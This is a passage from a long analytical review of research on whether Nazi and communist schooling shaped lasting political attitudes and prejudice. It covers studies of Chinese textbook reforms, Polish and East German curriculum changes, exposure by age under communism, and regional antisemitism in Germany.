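East Germans were also much more likely than West Germans to say that social conditions, not individual effort, determine how people's lives turn out. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln call this a basic tenet of communist ideology, which seems to point to doctrine rather than habit as the source. But it was also a fair description of life in East Germany. According to *Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella, 2016), schools chose pupils for the university track partly on their political commitment and family background. Planners fixed the number of apprenticeships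 in each firm, and an official East German survey found that about a third of apprentices ended up in an occupation unrelated to their original wishes. A person could conclude from this that effort counts for little without believing in Marxism.

If habit explains the gap, a state with the same economy but no civics lessons would have left people with much the same attitudes, and the gap would be weak evidence of the effects of indoctrination.

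### How Voigtländer and Voth credit the schools

Habit is a weaker alternative explanation in the Nazi case, because people did not depend on antisemitism as they depend on a pension. However, German children of the 1930s heard antisemitic messages from the radio, the cinema, the party and their families as well as from teachers. Voigtländer and Voth tried to find out which of these sources had made Germans born in that decade unusually antisemitic.

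They collected the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in each city. If broadcasts or films had caused this generation's antisemitism, the gap between it and other generations should be larger in cities with more radios or cinemas. A strong local party might also have spread the message more thoroughly and silenced people who disagreed. None of the three measures predicted how much more antisemitic this generation was. The estimates were close to zero with narrow margins of error, which rules out large effects of these local differences.

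Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth organisations, which reached children everywhere, probably mattered most. They could not measure the effect of schooling with these data because the regime changed the schools in every town at about the same time, leaving no pupils who had missed the new lessons to compare with the rest.

Radio could have had an effect despite the null result for radio subscriptions. A child whose parents had no set could have listened at a neighbour's house, and if most children heard the broadcasts somewhere, a few more sets per hundred people would have made little difference. Moves between towns since childhood would also have weakened any local pattern, although votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 still predicted a larger effect in the same data.

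Besides schooling, the process of elimination leaves everything else that was much the same across the country, including the race laws, the public humiliation of Jews and the way adults talked about them. Schools are the most plausible cause because they held children for hours a day and used textbooks the regime had rewritten to indoctrinate them. This is a judgement about history that the survey results do not test.

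### When only the lessons changed

A direct test compares people who had different lessons but otherwise similar lives. School reforms in three countries come close to allowing this. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, studied new politics textbooks in China. Costa-Font, García-Hombrados and Nicińska (2020), in *Long-Lasting Effects of Communist Indoctrination in School*, studied the removal of Marxism-Leninism from Polish lessons in 1954. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella studied the reform of East German schools after the Wall fell. Of the three groups, only Cantoni, Chen and colleagues asked people what they believed.

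| Study | People studied | Time since the change or the lessons | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantoni and colleagues | Nearly 2,000 Peking University students, surveyed in 2013 | About 1 to 4 years after leaving school | Political and economic attitudes, some behaviour |
| Costa-Font and colleagues | 200,706 Poles aged 50 to 59 in the 2002 census | 48 years after the reform | Education and employment |
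| Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella | Germans aged 31 to 35, surveyed from 2005 to 2008 | 15 to 18 years after reunification | Degrees, jobs and wages |

### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces switched one after another to new textbooks for the last three years of school. The education ministry said in 2001 that the reform should give students "a correct worldview". The new politics books said more about the rule of law and about orderly participation in politics, which meant participation under the Communist Party's leadership. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. The new economics volume described state-owned firms as the backbone of the economy and blamed unregulated markets for waste, instability and inequality.

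Pupils who entered upper secondary school in the year of the switch used the new books for all three years, while those a year ahead kept the old ones, because the university entrance exam tested each group on its own curriculum. Cantoni and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring school years within a province. They subtracted the difference between the same two school years in provinces that did not switch at the same time, which removes changes in young people's opinions that were shared across provinces. About 94% of students correctly identified the cover of the textbook they should have had, so the reform reached classrooms on schedule.

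The new books shifted students' attitudes to government, political institutions and the economy in the intended direction, by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had used them trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic but were warier of leaving decisions to ordinary people, which is close to what the books taught. They were also more sceptical of free markets, though only one question covered this. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting in general.

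The effects were largest on trust in local government, which rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated that, among students who would not otherwise have held the view the government wanted, the books persuaded a median of 8% across all the questions. Similar calculations for the American channel Fox News had given 3% to 8%.

Some of the government's aims failed. The students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change measurably, and their concern for the environment, which the books were meant to raise, stayed the same or fell slightly. Behaviour changed less than opinion. Students with the new books were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which fits their distrust of markets, but they were no more politically active.

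Students may have learned which answers are acceptable without changing their minds. Cantoni and colleagues reply that the survey was private and online, that its questions did not resemble exam questions, and that answers varied widely. About 65% of students rated their trust in local government 3 or lower out of 5. More cautious students, who should have been the most likely to give acceptable answers, did not show larger effects. Conformity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a survey conducted while the regime is in power cannot rule that out.

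The sample is a bigger limitation. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded. The researchers later persuaded 347 students who had not taken part to fill in a paper version, and the effect had the same sign as before on 8 of the 12 summary measures. The results on government and markets held up well, but those on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders did not. Peking University students had also done exceptionally well at school and had presumably learned the textbooks better than most. But they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which should make them harder to persuade. It is hard to tell which matters more.

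The study compares one official textbook with another, so it probably understates the full effect of political schooling. It also shows only that the effects lasted a few years, in people who still lived under the government that had approved the books.

### Removing Marxism-Leninism in Poland

Polish schools introduced heavy Marxist-Leninist teaching in 1948. Primary pupils heard a story about an American millionaire who grew rich by exploiting his workers and left his money to his dog, while children nearby lived in poverty. After Stalin's death, the education ministry took the ideology out of history, Polish, mathematics, chemistry and physical education, starting in the 1954/55 school year. Weekly teaching fell from 29 hours to 26, and Costa-Font and colleagues report that nothing else in the curriculum changed. Schools still promoted communist values, but more mildly.

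The comparison depends on birth dates. Polish children started school in September of the year in which they turned seven, so a child born in December 1944 started in 1951 and one born in January 1945 started in 1952. When the reform came, the younger child was a grade behind, and so had one more year of the new lessons and one fewer of the old. Otherwise, the two grew up in the same country at almost the same time.

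The January child was also older than most classmates, which can help at school. To allow for this, Costa-Font and colleagues measured the same birthday gap among people who started school after the reform, whose lessons did not differ, and subtracted it.

They found that each year of the new lessons instead of the old ones raised the chance of finishing secondary school by 1.6 percentage points, of finishing university by 1.1 points and of being in work in 2002 by 1.5 points. In the whole sample, 38% had finished secondary school, 15% had a degree and 47% were in work. The published version, *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school* (Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska, 2024), put the three effects at 1.15, 1.42 and 1.69 points, according to DELab, a research centre at the University of Warsaw. The exact figures evidently depend on choices in the analysis, but all three effects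 are between one and two points in both versions.

The shorter school week probably does not explain the gain, since losing three hours of teaching a week should, if anything, have harmed pupils' education. But the reform also ended compulsory ideological training for teachers, and Costa-Font and colleagues describe a wider shift in schools from rewarding obedience to allowing curiosity and ambition. Their results therefore combine the effects of the doctrine and the way schools taught it.

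They also tested the Polish reform of 1989/90, which abolished communist civics, and found no significant effect. They argue that the reform had little indoctrination left to remove, because in the 1980s many Polish teachers supported the opposition movement Solidarity and hardly anyone took the ideological subjects seriously.

The contrast between the two reforms is weaker than it sounds. For children in compulsory schooling in 1989, the estimated effects on secondary school, university and work were 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 points, not much smaller than those for 1954. They were not statistically significant, mainly because the sample was a fifth of the size, which made the margins of error wider. Another method found a clear effect on employment. A separate test on older pupils gave some positive and some negative estimates, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but the evidence does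 not establish that the later reform made no difference.

None of this shows what the pupils believed. A child who spent years memorising doctrine may have left school early because it bored her or taught her little, and kept none of the doctrine. Costa-Font and colleagues use other surveys to show that people who value critical thinking and individualism tend to have more education and better prospects at work, but they warn that this doesn't prove the reform worked by changing values.

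### A year less of socialist schooling in East Germany

Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella also compared East Germans by birthday. Children who turned six by the end of May started school that September, and those who turned six later waited another year. Of two children born in 1975, one in April and one in July, the first was in ninth grade when the Wall fell and the second in eighth, so the second had a year less of socialist schooling. They used West Germans with the same birthdays, whose schools did not change, to measure how much of any difference came from starting school older.

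A year less of socialist schooling raised the chance of completing a university degree by about 2 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 15% of East Germans of this age had a degree. The effect was about the same for those born between 1971 and 1973 as for those born between 1974 and 1977. The older group had mostly finished tenth grade by the summer of 1990. Had they been born earlier, they could have been denied a place on the university track before the political restrictions on entry were lifted. The younger group was still in tenth grade or below, so they avoided some of the teaching in two explicitly socialist subjects, which took up almost 14% of teaching time in grades 7 to 10.

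The younger group is therefore the better test of the effect of teaching. In that group, men who had an extra year of socialist schooling were later less likely to have a job and worked fewer hours, but women showed no such difference. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella suspect that socialist schooling passed on values that were of little use in a market economy.

But the reform changed much more than doctrine. Teachers gained freedom from rigid weekly plans, lessons began to reward independent thinking, and about 20% of teachers lost their jobs. East German lessons had presented theories as dogma to memorise, which is poor preparation for university regardless of the content. The study separates schooling from the rest of life under the regime better than the surveys of attitudes do, but it cannot separate the effects of socialist ideas from those of authoritarian teaching. It also did not measure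 views on the role of the state, so it does not settle whether doctrine or habit produced the East-West gap.

### Evidence from other regimes

Research on other regimes' schools suggests that the effects of lesson content are easily confused with the effects of everything else a school does. Costa-Font and Nicińska (2026), in *Long-lasting health effects of Soviet education*, compared people in several European countries who did and did not have Soviet-style communist schooling. They found that communist schooling improved health beyond the effect of longer compulsory education alone. They attribute this to the priority the schools gave physical education and to a higher likelihood of marriage. Both would count as lasting effects of communist education, though neither has much to do with believing in communism.

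According to FEE, an American organisation that campaigns for free markets, another study followed pupils who were taught a pro-Soviet, anti-capitalist curriculum and found that they earned about 10% less as adults. Their education and cognitive ability did not explain the difference. They had more often chosen public-sector or artistic careers, which fits the idea that the lessons had changed what they wanted from work. This would be stronger evidence of lasting values than the Polish or East German results, but FEE is not a neutral source, and career choice is only an indirect sign of belief.

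Lindskog and Carelli (2024) combined data on reforms of compulsory schooling in 15 European countries with surveys of adults' support for autocratic leaders. Such reforms mainly change how long people stay at school, so the researchers also took into account the ideology in the curriculum and the convictions of teachers. They conclude that the effect of education depends on the regime's ideology and on contact between people, which implies that textbooks may have little effect unless teachers believe what they teach.

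Fascist Italy and Francoist Spain are harder to assess. Nicińska (2024), who studied the Polish reform, says it is still unclear whether indoctrination by non-communist dictatorships did similar harm. She suspects that it did, because the harm in Poland seems to have come from suppressing pupils' initiative, which dictatorships of any ideology may do.

### Could lessons alone have been enough?

There is good evidence that a curriculum by itself changes political attitudes, but it covers only one to four years after school. The evidence covering decades is about degrees, jobs and health. To judge whether lessons alone could have produced the attitudes in the German surveys, we therefore have to compare the sizes of the effects and guess how much they fade.

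On the broad measure, the extra hostility to Jews among Germans born in the 1930s is about 0.17 to 0.30 standard deviations. The Chinese textbooks moved attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations within a few years, so lessons of that strength could explain much of the German result only if their effect hardly faded in half a century. But Nazi lessons were probably stronger, since they ran through every subject, began at age six, and were reinforced outside school.

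The gap between East and West Germans' views on state provision is a little under half a standard deviation, if opinions follow a bell curve. That is at least twice the usual effect of the Chinese textbooks. East German children had ten years of socialist schooling, compared with three years of the Chinese textbooks, so lessons may have contributed a good deal. But a gap this large is easier to explain if people had also grown used to a state that provided for them.

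## Did exposure in childhood leave a deeper mark than exposure in adulthood?

If regimes indoctrinated people mainly through school, a year under a regime in childhood should have left a deeper mark than a year in adulthood. Adult years should matter more if people mainly got used to a state that provided jobs and pensions. Pop-Eleches and Tucker tested this for communism by splitting each person's years under the regime at age 18. Their two analyses, which used different surveys, gave opposite results.

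### What the theories predict

The persistence view holds that what people absorb before adulthood is hard to change, so childhood exposure should have the larger effect. Pop-Eleches and Tucker also expected this in their 2017 book, *Communism's Shadow*, because they thought adults would better resist a regime's message. If people instead revise their views throughout life, adult exposure should matter at least as much, especially exposure in the most recent years.

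Dividing exposure at age 18 makes the impressionable years hypothesis harder to test. The formative period it proposes runs from about 17 or 18 to 25, so almost all of it counts as adult exposure. A strong effect of adult exposure could therefore come entirely from people's late teens and early twenties. Neither of the two analyses separates those years from later ones.

Childhood exposure could have a larger effect per year than adult exposure and still have a smaller total effect, because it can't exceed 12 years. Someone who lived under communism from age 6 to 50 had 33 adult years of it. Even if each childhood year had twice the effect of an adult year, that person's adult years would have had a larger total effect.

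### Two analyses of communism

In the 2014 study, Pop-Eleches and Tucker compared people within the same country and survey year. Each year of childhood exposure lowered support for democracy by 0.007 points on their index, and adult exposure had no effect. Support for capitalism fell by 0.005 points for each childhood year and 0.003 for each adult year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At those rates, 12 childhood years would lower support by 0.06 points and 33 adult years by 0.10.

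In their book, they used the World Values Survey and found that adult exposure had a larger effect than childhood exposure on attitudes toward democracy, markets and state welfare. The table shows the effect of ten more years of childhood or adult exposure, in standard deviations, among people in the same country. The 2014 figures are approximate conversions from the study's own scale.

| Support for | Ten more years at ages 6 to 17 | Ten more years from age 18 |
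|---|---|---|
| Democracy, 2014 study | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Capitalism, 2014 study | −0.07 | −0.04 (borderline) |
| Democracy, 2017 book | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.07 |
| Markets, 2017 book | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| State welfare, 2017 book | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Gender equality, 2017 book | +0.08 | +0.02 (not significant) |

In the book, a year of exposure in adulthood had more than twice the effect of a year in childhood on support for markets and state welfare. Childhood exposure had no clear effect on support for democracy. The authors called this surprising, noting that even theories of lifelong learning had never predicted an effect in adulthood alone.

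*Early adulthood economic experiences and the formation of democratic support* (2023) still cites the 2014 study as evidence that contact with a regime early in life increases later support for it. The book's results on democracy fit that claim poorly.

### Why the results differ

The two analyses used different comparisons to separate the effect of age from that of adult exposure. Both found that, among people who had been adults under communism, support for democracy was about 0.003 to 0.004 standard deviations lower for each extra year of age. The 2014 study covered only post-communist countries and attributed the whole difference to age. The book also included countries that had never been communist and estimated that support for democracy rises with age. It therefore attributed the lower support among older people in post-communist countries to a substantial negative effect of adult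 exposure.

Age can explain why the 2014 study found no effect of adult exposure on support for democracy. It can't explain why childhood exposure mattered more than adult exposure in that study but less in the book. Among people who turned six under communism, changing the assumption about age shifts the estimated childhood and adult effects by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

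The reversal more likely arose because the surveys took place at different times. To estimate the effect of childhood years under communism, researchers need people who had few of them, and in 1990 to 1992 nearly all such people were old. A Pole born in 1925 was already an adult when communism arrived, while one born in 1940 spent all 12 childhood years under it. The youngest adults surveyed had also grown up almost entirely under communism, so they provided little contrast.

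The book's democracy data come from surveys between 1994 and 2009, and its data on markets and welfare begin with the 1990–93 round. By the later surveys, many adults born in the 1970s and 1980s had spent only part of their childhood under communism, or none of it. The book's estimate of the childhood effect therefore depends partly on how much a school year in the 1980s affected people. Pop-Eleches and Tucker point out that people in many places were more sceptical of communist propaganda by then. A school year under Stalin may have had a larger effect.

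The 2014 study gives this explanation mixed support. For democracy, the difference between the effects of childhood and adult exposure was larger in the 1990 to 1992 surveys than in the 1998 to 2001 surveys, as the explanation predicts, but for capitalism the difference was larger in the later surveys.

The surveys also asked different questions, so some of the difference between their results may reflect what each one measured. The 2014 questions on capitalism were close to what schools had taught, while the World Values Survey asked about topics such as privatisation and freedom for firms, which affected adults through their work. On democracy, the 2014 survey asked mainly about particular institutions, while the World Values Survey asked people to judge democracy against other systems of government.

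The book's results are the better evidence on attitudes across the post-communist world around 2000, because they come from far more people and show the same pattern for three attitudes. They are less useful for judging what schools achieved in the early decades of communism.

### Did schooling make adults easier to persuade?

Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest two reasons why adult exposure might matter more. Politics may have mattered little in children's lives, whereas adults dealt with the party and the state constantly and knew what they could gain or lose by following the party line. Communist schools may also have been better at weakening people's resistance to later messages than at instilling beliefs directly.

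The book tests the second idea by asking whether the effect of adult exposure depends on how much early exposure a person had. It did for support for markets. Each adult year under communism lowered that support by about 0.007 standard deviations among people with no early exposure, and by about 0.012, or roughly 70% more, among those who had spent all 12 childhood years under communism.

Among people who lived under communism only as children, each year of exposure slightly increased support for markets. The estimates imply that a person needed about 16 adult years under communism before childhood years began to reduce that support. But the people with only childhood exposure were born in the 1970s and 1980s, so this result may be specific to late communism. Pop-Eleches and Tucker acknowledge that it might have been different if communism had collapsed in the early 1960s. They found no clear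 interaction between childhood and adult exposure in support for democracy or state welfare.

A second test used the Life in Transition Survey, which covered nearly all post-communist countries in 2006 and 2010. If communist schooling had weakened people's resistance, its effect should grow with the time they later lived under the regime, but if it had changed their beliefs directly, that time should make no difference.

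The results fit the second possibility better. People who went to school under communism were less supportive of markets than those who went to school before it. Exposure also had about 50% more effect on people with a communist education than on others. Among people with long exposure, those who had gone to communist schools were more hostile to markets than those who had not, though this result was only marginally significant. Among people with short exposure, there was no such difference.

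Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's study of East and West Germans provides another test of how much adult exposure matters. East Germans born before 1931 were at least 14 when the war ended, so they spent at most about three years of childhood under communism. Yet their views on state provision differed from those of West Germans about as much as the views of East Germans born from 1931 to 1945, many of whom had grown up under the regime.

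The gap in pro-state preference was less than half as large among East Germans born between 1961 and 1975 as in older generations, although most of the younger group had spent their whole childhood under the regime. Childhood exposure was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong pro-state preference. Emigration before 1961 may have widened the gap in the older generations, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of adult exposure.

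### The exception of gender equality

Communist doctrine also promoted equality between the sexes. The book measured support for it by asking whether men make better political leaders, whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl, and whether men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Childhood exposure had a clearer effect on this support than adult exposure did. Twelve childhood years under communism raised it by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

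In an interview with ZOiS, Pop-Eleches said that adult exposure had the opposite effect, but the evidence for this in the book is weaker. In the main models, the effect of adult exposure was slightly positive or slightly negative, depending on whether the comparison was within countries, and it was never statistically significant. A negative effect appeared in only one model, among people with no early exposure, and it was marginal. It disappeared among people who had grown up entirely under communism, and when the researchers compared people only within the same country.

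Tucker suggested in the interview that schools were one area of communist society where the regimes acted on their doctrine of equality. Girls and boys had similar access to education, so pupils could see the doctrine in practice. Adults saw less of it, because men dominated political leadership and family life remained traditional.

The answers to the separate questions broadly fit this explanation. Childhood exposure increased support for equality at work and, to a lesser extent, in higher education. Adult exposure reduced support for women as political leaders, which makes sense if people had seen almost no women lead. It also reduced support for equality in higher education, which the explanation does not predict.

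The explanation is plausible, but Pop-Eleches and Tucker offered it after seeing the results, and the surveys included no questions about what people's schools had been like. It would also fit the Nazi case, since teachers who humiliated Jewish pupils in class were acting on the doctrine as well as teaching it.

### Children who knew only the end of the Nazi regime

Germans born in the 1930s were aged 6 to 15 in 1945, so they had no adult exposure to the Nazi regime, but about 10% of them were committed antisemites half a century later. Their childhood exposure had a lasting effect without adult exposure to reinforce it, contrary to what the evidence on markets from communist countries would have suggested.

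What the regimes taught may help explain the difference. Children can understand hostility to a group long before they can understand arguments about private ownership or multiparty elections, and the research on preschool children that Voigtländer and Voth cite is consistent with this. However, this comparison involves only one regime and one prejudice, and the communist surveys did not measure hostility to a group that the regime had taught children to hate.

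The German surveys also can't show whether adult exposure to the Nazi regime would have had a larger or smaller effect than childhood exposure. People who were already 18 when Hitler came to power were over 80 by the 1996 survey, and few were left to interview. Germans born in the 1920s spent more of their childhood under the regime, and some also lived under it as adults, but the war probably killed many of the most committed men.

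On the broad measure of antisemitism, the gap between the affected generations and everyone else was almost the same whether or not the affected group included people born in the 1920s. If hostility had increased steadily with each additional year under the regime, including them should have widened the gap noticeably. The two estimates have different comparison groups, so this is only a rough check.

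The results give less evidence about the youngest children than the range of 6 to 15 suggests. Counting from age six, a child born in 1930 had nine years of exposure, one born in 1935 had four, and one born in 1939 had almost none. Voigtländer and Voth report the share of committed antisemites only by decade of birth. An average of 10% for the 1930s could mean that 10% of people born in each year were committed antisemites, or that 16% of those born in the first half of the decade were and 4% of those born in the second half. That 4% would be no higher than in the neighbouring generations.

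The working paper's figure for people born from 1935 to 1944 is weak evidence of some effect on the younger children. But the two surveys found only about eight committed antisemites per birth year in the 1930s generation, too few to show the youngest age at which Nazi teaching had a lasting effect.

### Weighting the years of a life

Dividing exposure at age 18 treats ages 6 and 17 as equivalent, and ages 18 and 60 as well. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) used a more gradual method and found that Americans who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares.

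They summarised each person's experience as an average of past returns in which some years count for more than others. The weight on a year is proportional to the person's age in that year, raised to the power λ. For someone who is now A years old, the weight on the year when they were aged a is

w(a) = a^λ / (1^λ + 2^λ + … + (A − 1)^λ)

The denominator makes the weights add up to one. Every year counts equally if λ is zero, recent years count more if it is positive, and early years count more if it is negative. The table shows the effect on ages 6 to 17, the period of early exposure.

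| λ | Weight on ages 6–17 for a person of 30 | Weight on ages 6–17 for a person of 60 | Weight of a year at 10 relative to a year at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 20% | Equal |
| 1 | 32% | 8% | One quarter |
| −1 | 29% | 25% | Four times |

For a person of 60, λ = −1 gives the first five years of life almost half of the total weight, so ages 6 to 17 get only slightly more than they would with equal weights. For political doctrine, it would make more sense to start counting at six, which would give ages 6 to 17 about 49% of the weight.

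NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a research summary, says that investing experiences early in life leave an impression that fades only very slowly. In the working paper, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) found that recent returns had stronger effects than earlier ones, which implies a positive λ, but that early experiences still had a significant influence several decades later. Both results fit the formula, in which a positive λ reduces the weight on early years without removing it.

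The formula can also roughly describe the two results on communism, although neither the book nor the 2014 study estimated λ. With λ = 1, an average year between ages 18 and 45 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average year between 6 and 17. That is fairly close to the book's results, in which an adult year under communism had 2.6 times the effect of a childhood year on support for markets and 2.4 times the effect on support for state welfare. In the 2014 study, childhood years had more effect than adult years on attitudes to capitalism, which would require a λ of about −0.5.

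The formula can't represent the impressionable years hypothesis, because its weights either rise or fall throughout life and so cannot peak in early adulthood. Evidence about investors is also an imperfect guide to how people acquire political beliefs. Few children own shares, so it is unsurprising that returns during childhood matter less.

The 1930s generation in Germany is difficult to explain with a positive λ. A German born in 1933 and interviewed in 1996 had spent the first 12 years of life under the Nazis, but with λ = 1, those years carry only about 4% of the weight. Little of what this generation learned as children should have survived if later experience had steadily contradicted it. But a year in West Germany in 1960 may have taught an adult nothing about Jews, in which case it should carry little weight in forming attitudes toward them, however recent it was.

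## Why did indoctrination take hold in some places and groups and not in others?

How long people lived under a regime, and at what ages, predicts their attitudes only on average. In the German surveys of 1996 and 2006, 48% of respondents in Lower Bavaria rejected equal rights for Jews, compared with 10% in Hamburg, although the Nazi government had run the schools in both places.

Some measured differences between places arise by chance. Voigtländer and Voth found no committed antisemites in nearly half of their 264 towns and a share of 15% or more in one town in ten, but they had only about 20 respondents per town. If 4% of people everywhere were committed antisemites, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 44% of the time. Better evidence that indoctrination worked unevenly would be a local condition that existed before the regime and predicts where its effect was largest.

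### Old prejudice and Nazi teaching

Political antisemitism in Germany was much older than the Nazi party. In 1881, 265,000 people signed a petition asking Chancellor Bismarck to restrict Jewish immigration, bar Jews from teaching and the army, and revoke their equal rights. From the 1890s, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood in national elections. They stayed small nationally but won more than 40% of the vote in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth averaged their vote share over six elections between 1890 and 1912 to measure how antisemitic each place had been before the First World War.

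A century later, a little over 2% of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had done worst, and nearly 8% in the third where they had done best. Prejudice passed down within families could have produced that gap without any help from the Nazis. The researchers therefore also asked whether the generation born in the 1930s stood out more in places with a larger antisemitic vote before 1914. With their full set of controls, the extra share of committed antisemites in this generation, compared with everyone else in similar places, was

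excess = 0.043 + 0.399 × v

where v is the old vote share, so that 10% is 0.10. The table gives the results for several vote shares, along with the same calculation for the broad measure of antisemitism.

| Vote for antisemitic parties, 1890–1912 | Extra committed antisemites among those born in the 1930s | Extra points on the broad measure (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 points | 0.29 |
| 5% | 6.3 points | 0.39 |
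| 10% | 8.3 points | 0.49 |
| 20% | 12.3 points | 0.69 |

The generation's excess was almost twice as large where the parties had won 10% of the old vote as where they had won none. That 10-point difference in the vote added 4 points to the excess, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 7.2 points.

Where the old vote was ten percentage points higher, the share of committed antisemites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s. Among people born in other decades it was only 0.4 points higher, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Local tradition therefore mattered mainly for the generation that went to Nazi schools.

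In the first row of the table, where antisemitic parties had won no votes, the 1930s generation still had an excess of 4.3 points. Old prejudice made Nazi teaching more effective, but the teaching did not depend on it. However, a vote of zero does not prove that a place was free of prejudice, because in 104 of the 264 towns no antisemitic party had put up a candidate. The researchers counted these towns as zero, but found similar results when they left them out.

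Another explanation is that local prejudice had been fading from one generation to the next, so older people anywhere would reflect the votes of 1900 more closely than younger people. The model does not control for age, so it cannot rule this out directly. If fading were the cause, adding people born in the 1920s to the affected group should have left the link with old votes at least as strong, but it fell by about half, from 0.399 to 0.193. That favours Nazi teaching as the cause, though not decisively, because fewer men born in the 1920s survived the war in towns with more antisemitic activity, and losing them would also have weakened the link.

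### Confirmation bias, or nobody to disagree?

Voigtländer and Voth interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. They cite Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who argued that propaganda works only if it broadly agrees with existing beliefs. They also cite economic models in which people overreact to news that confirms a stereotype.

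This explanation is hard to apply to young children. A six-year-old in 1938 had few beliefs about Jews for a lesson to confirm. The lesson instead confirmed the beliefs of the child's parents, teachers and neighbours. In a town with a long antisemitic tradition, a child would have heard much the same things at home and in class. In other towns, somebody might have contradicted the teacher. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former Hitler Youth member who recalled that children like him never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were.

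They also suggest that people find an attitude more attractive when more of those around them hold it. The surveys did not record what respondents' parents had believed, so the data are not enough to separate these explanations. Confirmation bias would make indoctrination depend on the child's own mind, while the other explanations would make it depend on the adults nearby.

### Where Nazi radio backfired

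Evidence from the 1930s suggests that propaganda could even backfire. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated the strength of the radio signal in each city from the location and power of transmitters. They then compared cities with strong and weak reception on two signs of popular antisemitism. One was the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. The other was the number of letters residents sent to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938.

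A radio signal one standard deviation stronger went with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. Among cities that had a Jewish community in the Middle Ages, the effect differed by whether residents had carried out a pogrom during the Black Death of 1348–50. In cities with a pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In those without one, the stronger signal went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

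A medieval massacre is a remote measure of what people believed in 1935, but the 1924 vote for a far-right antisemitic party gave a similar pattern. The effect of radio on deportations was about twice as large where that vote was one standard deviation above average. It was also about twice as large in places with unusually unequal landholding. Adena and colleagues think people there were more anxious during the economic crisis and so easier to persuade.

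The broadcasts reduced denunciations in some places, which they would not have done if they had only let antisemites know that nobody would punish them for acting. Adena and colleagues conclude that they worked at least partly by changing listeners' minds, and that listeners who recognised the broadcasts as false came to think worse of the regime. Some of these listeners may have become more willing to hide Jews.

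The percentages are based on small numbers, since the average city sent fewer than two letters. Cities with better reception may also have differed in other ways, although signal strength did not predict earlier crime rates or attacks on Jews in the 1920s. More importantly, the study measures what people, presumably mostly adults, did under the regime, not what they believed decades later.

This may be why its results differ from Voigtländer and Voth's finding that radio ownership did not predict the later antisemitism of the 1930s generation. Opposite effects in different towns could also cancel out, but this is probably not the whole reason, because Adena and colleagues found a positive average effect.

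### Why Stalinism left a weaker trace

If indoctrination works better when a regime pushes it harder, the strictest communist governments should have left the deepest marks. Pop-Eleches and Tucker expected this in their 2014 study. They divided communist rule, after an initial takeover, into four types:

- Stalinism, the high point of orthodoxy and terror
- hardline rule after Stalinism, with little tolerance for dissent and an active secret police but no widespread terror
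- late communism, which they call post-totalitarian, when the party kept its monopoly but few people believed in the ideology
- reform communism, such as the Prague Spring or Gorbachev's perestroika

Hungary went through all four types of communist rule: Stalinism from 1948 to 1953, reform until 1956, hardline rule until 1960, and late communism until 1989. The researchers counted the years each person had lived under each type from age six. Their estimates compare people within the same country and survey year. The table converts these estimates into standard deviations for ten years of exposure.

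| Ten years under | Support for democracy | Support for capitalism |
|---|---|---|
| Stalinism | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.06 (borderline) |
| Hardline rule after Stalinism | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Late communism | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Reform communism | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.00 |

Childhood indoctrination left almost no trace under reform communism, as the researchers had expected, and a weak one under Stalinism. The trace was clearest under hardline and late communism. Late communism indoctrinated children at least as effectively as hardline rule, although its own officials had largely stopped believing in the ideology.

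Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest in a note that Stalinism may have produced both strong indoctrination and strong resistance, which would largely cancel out in an average, while reform communism produced little of either. They did not test this. If they are right, views should vary more among people with long exposure to Stalinism than among others, with more people at both extremes, even if the average is similar.

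Timing and the adjustment for age could also explain the difference between Stalinism and late communism. Stalinism had ended in most of these countries by the mid-1950s, so its effects had at least 35 years to fade before the first survey in 1990, while late communism was still recent. The estimate for Stalinism also relies heavily on the adjustment for age, because only older people had lived through it. In Hungary, for example, nobody born after 1947 was exposed to Stalinism by the usual count.

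In their 2019 study of left-authoritarians, people who combine left-wing views with weak support for democracy, Pop-Eleches and Tucker found what looks like the opposite. They grouped Stalinism with later hardline rule, and late communism with reform communism. Each year under the harsher kind of rule raised the chance of being left-authoritarian by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for each year under the softer kind.

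The categories explain some of the disagreement, since each combines a type that had a clear effect in 2014 with one that did not. The difference in the outcomes measured may explain more. A person counts as left-authoritarian only by accepting both parts of the regime's outlook. If Stalinism converted some people and repelled others, the converts would raise the share of left-authoritarians, while in an average score the people it repelled would offset them. The two results would then support the idea that the effects cancel out. But the studies also used different surveys and questions, so this explanation is a guess.

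### Measuring how hard a regime tried

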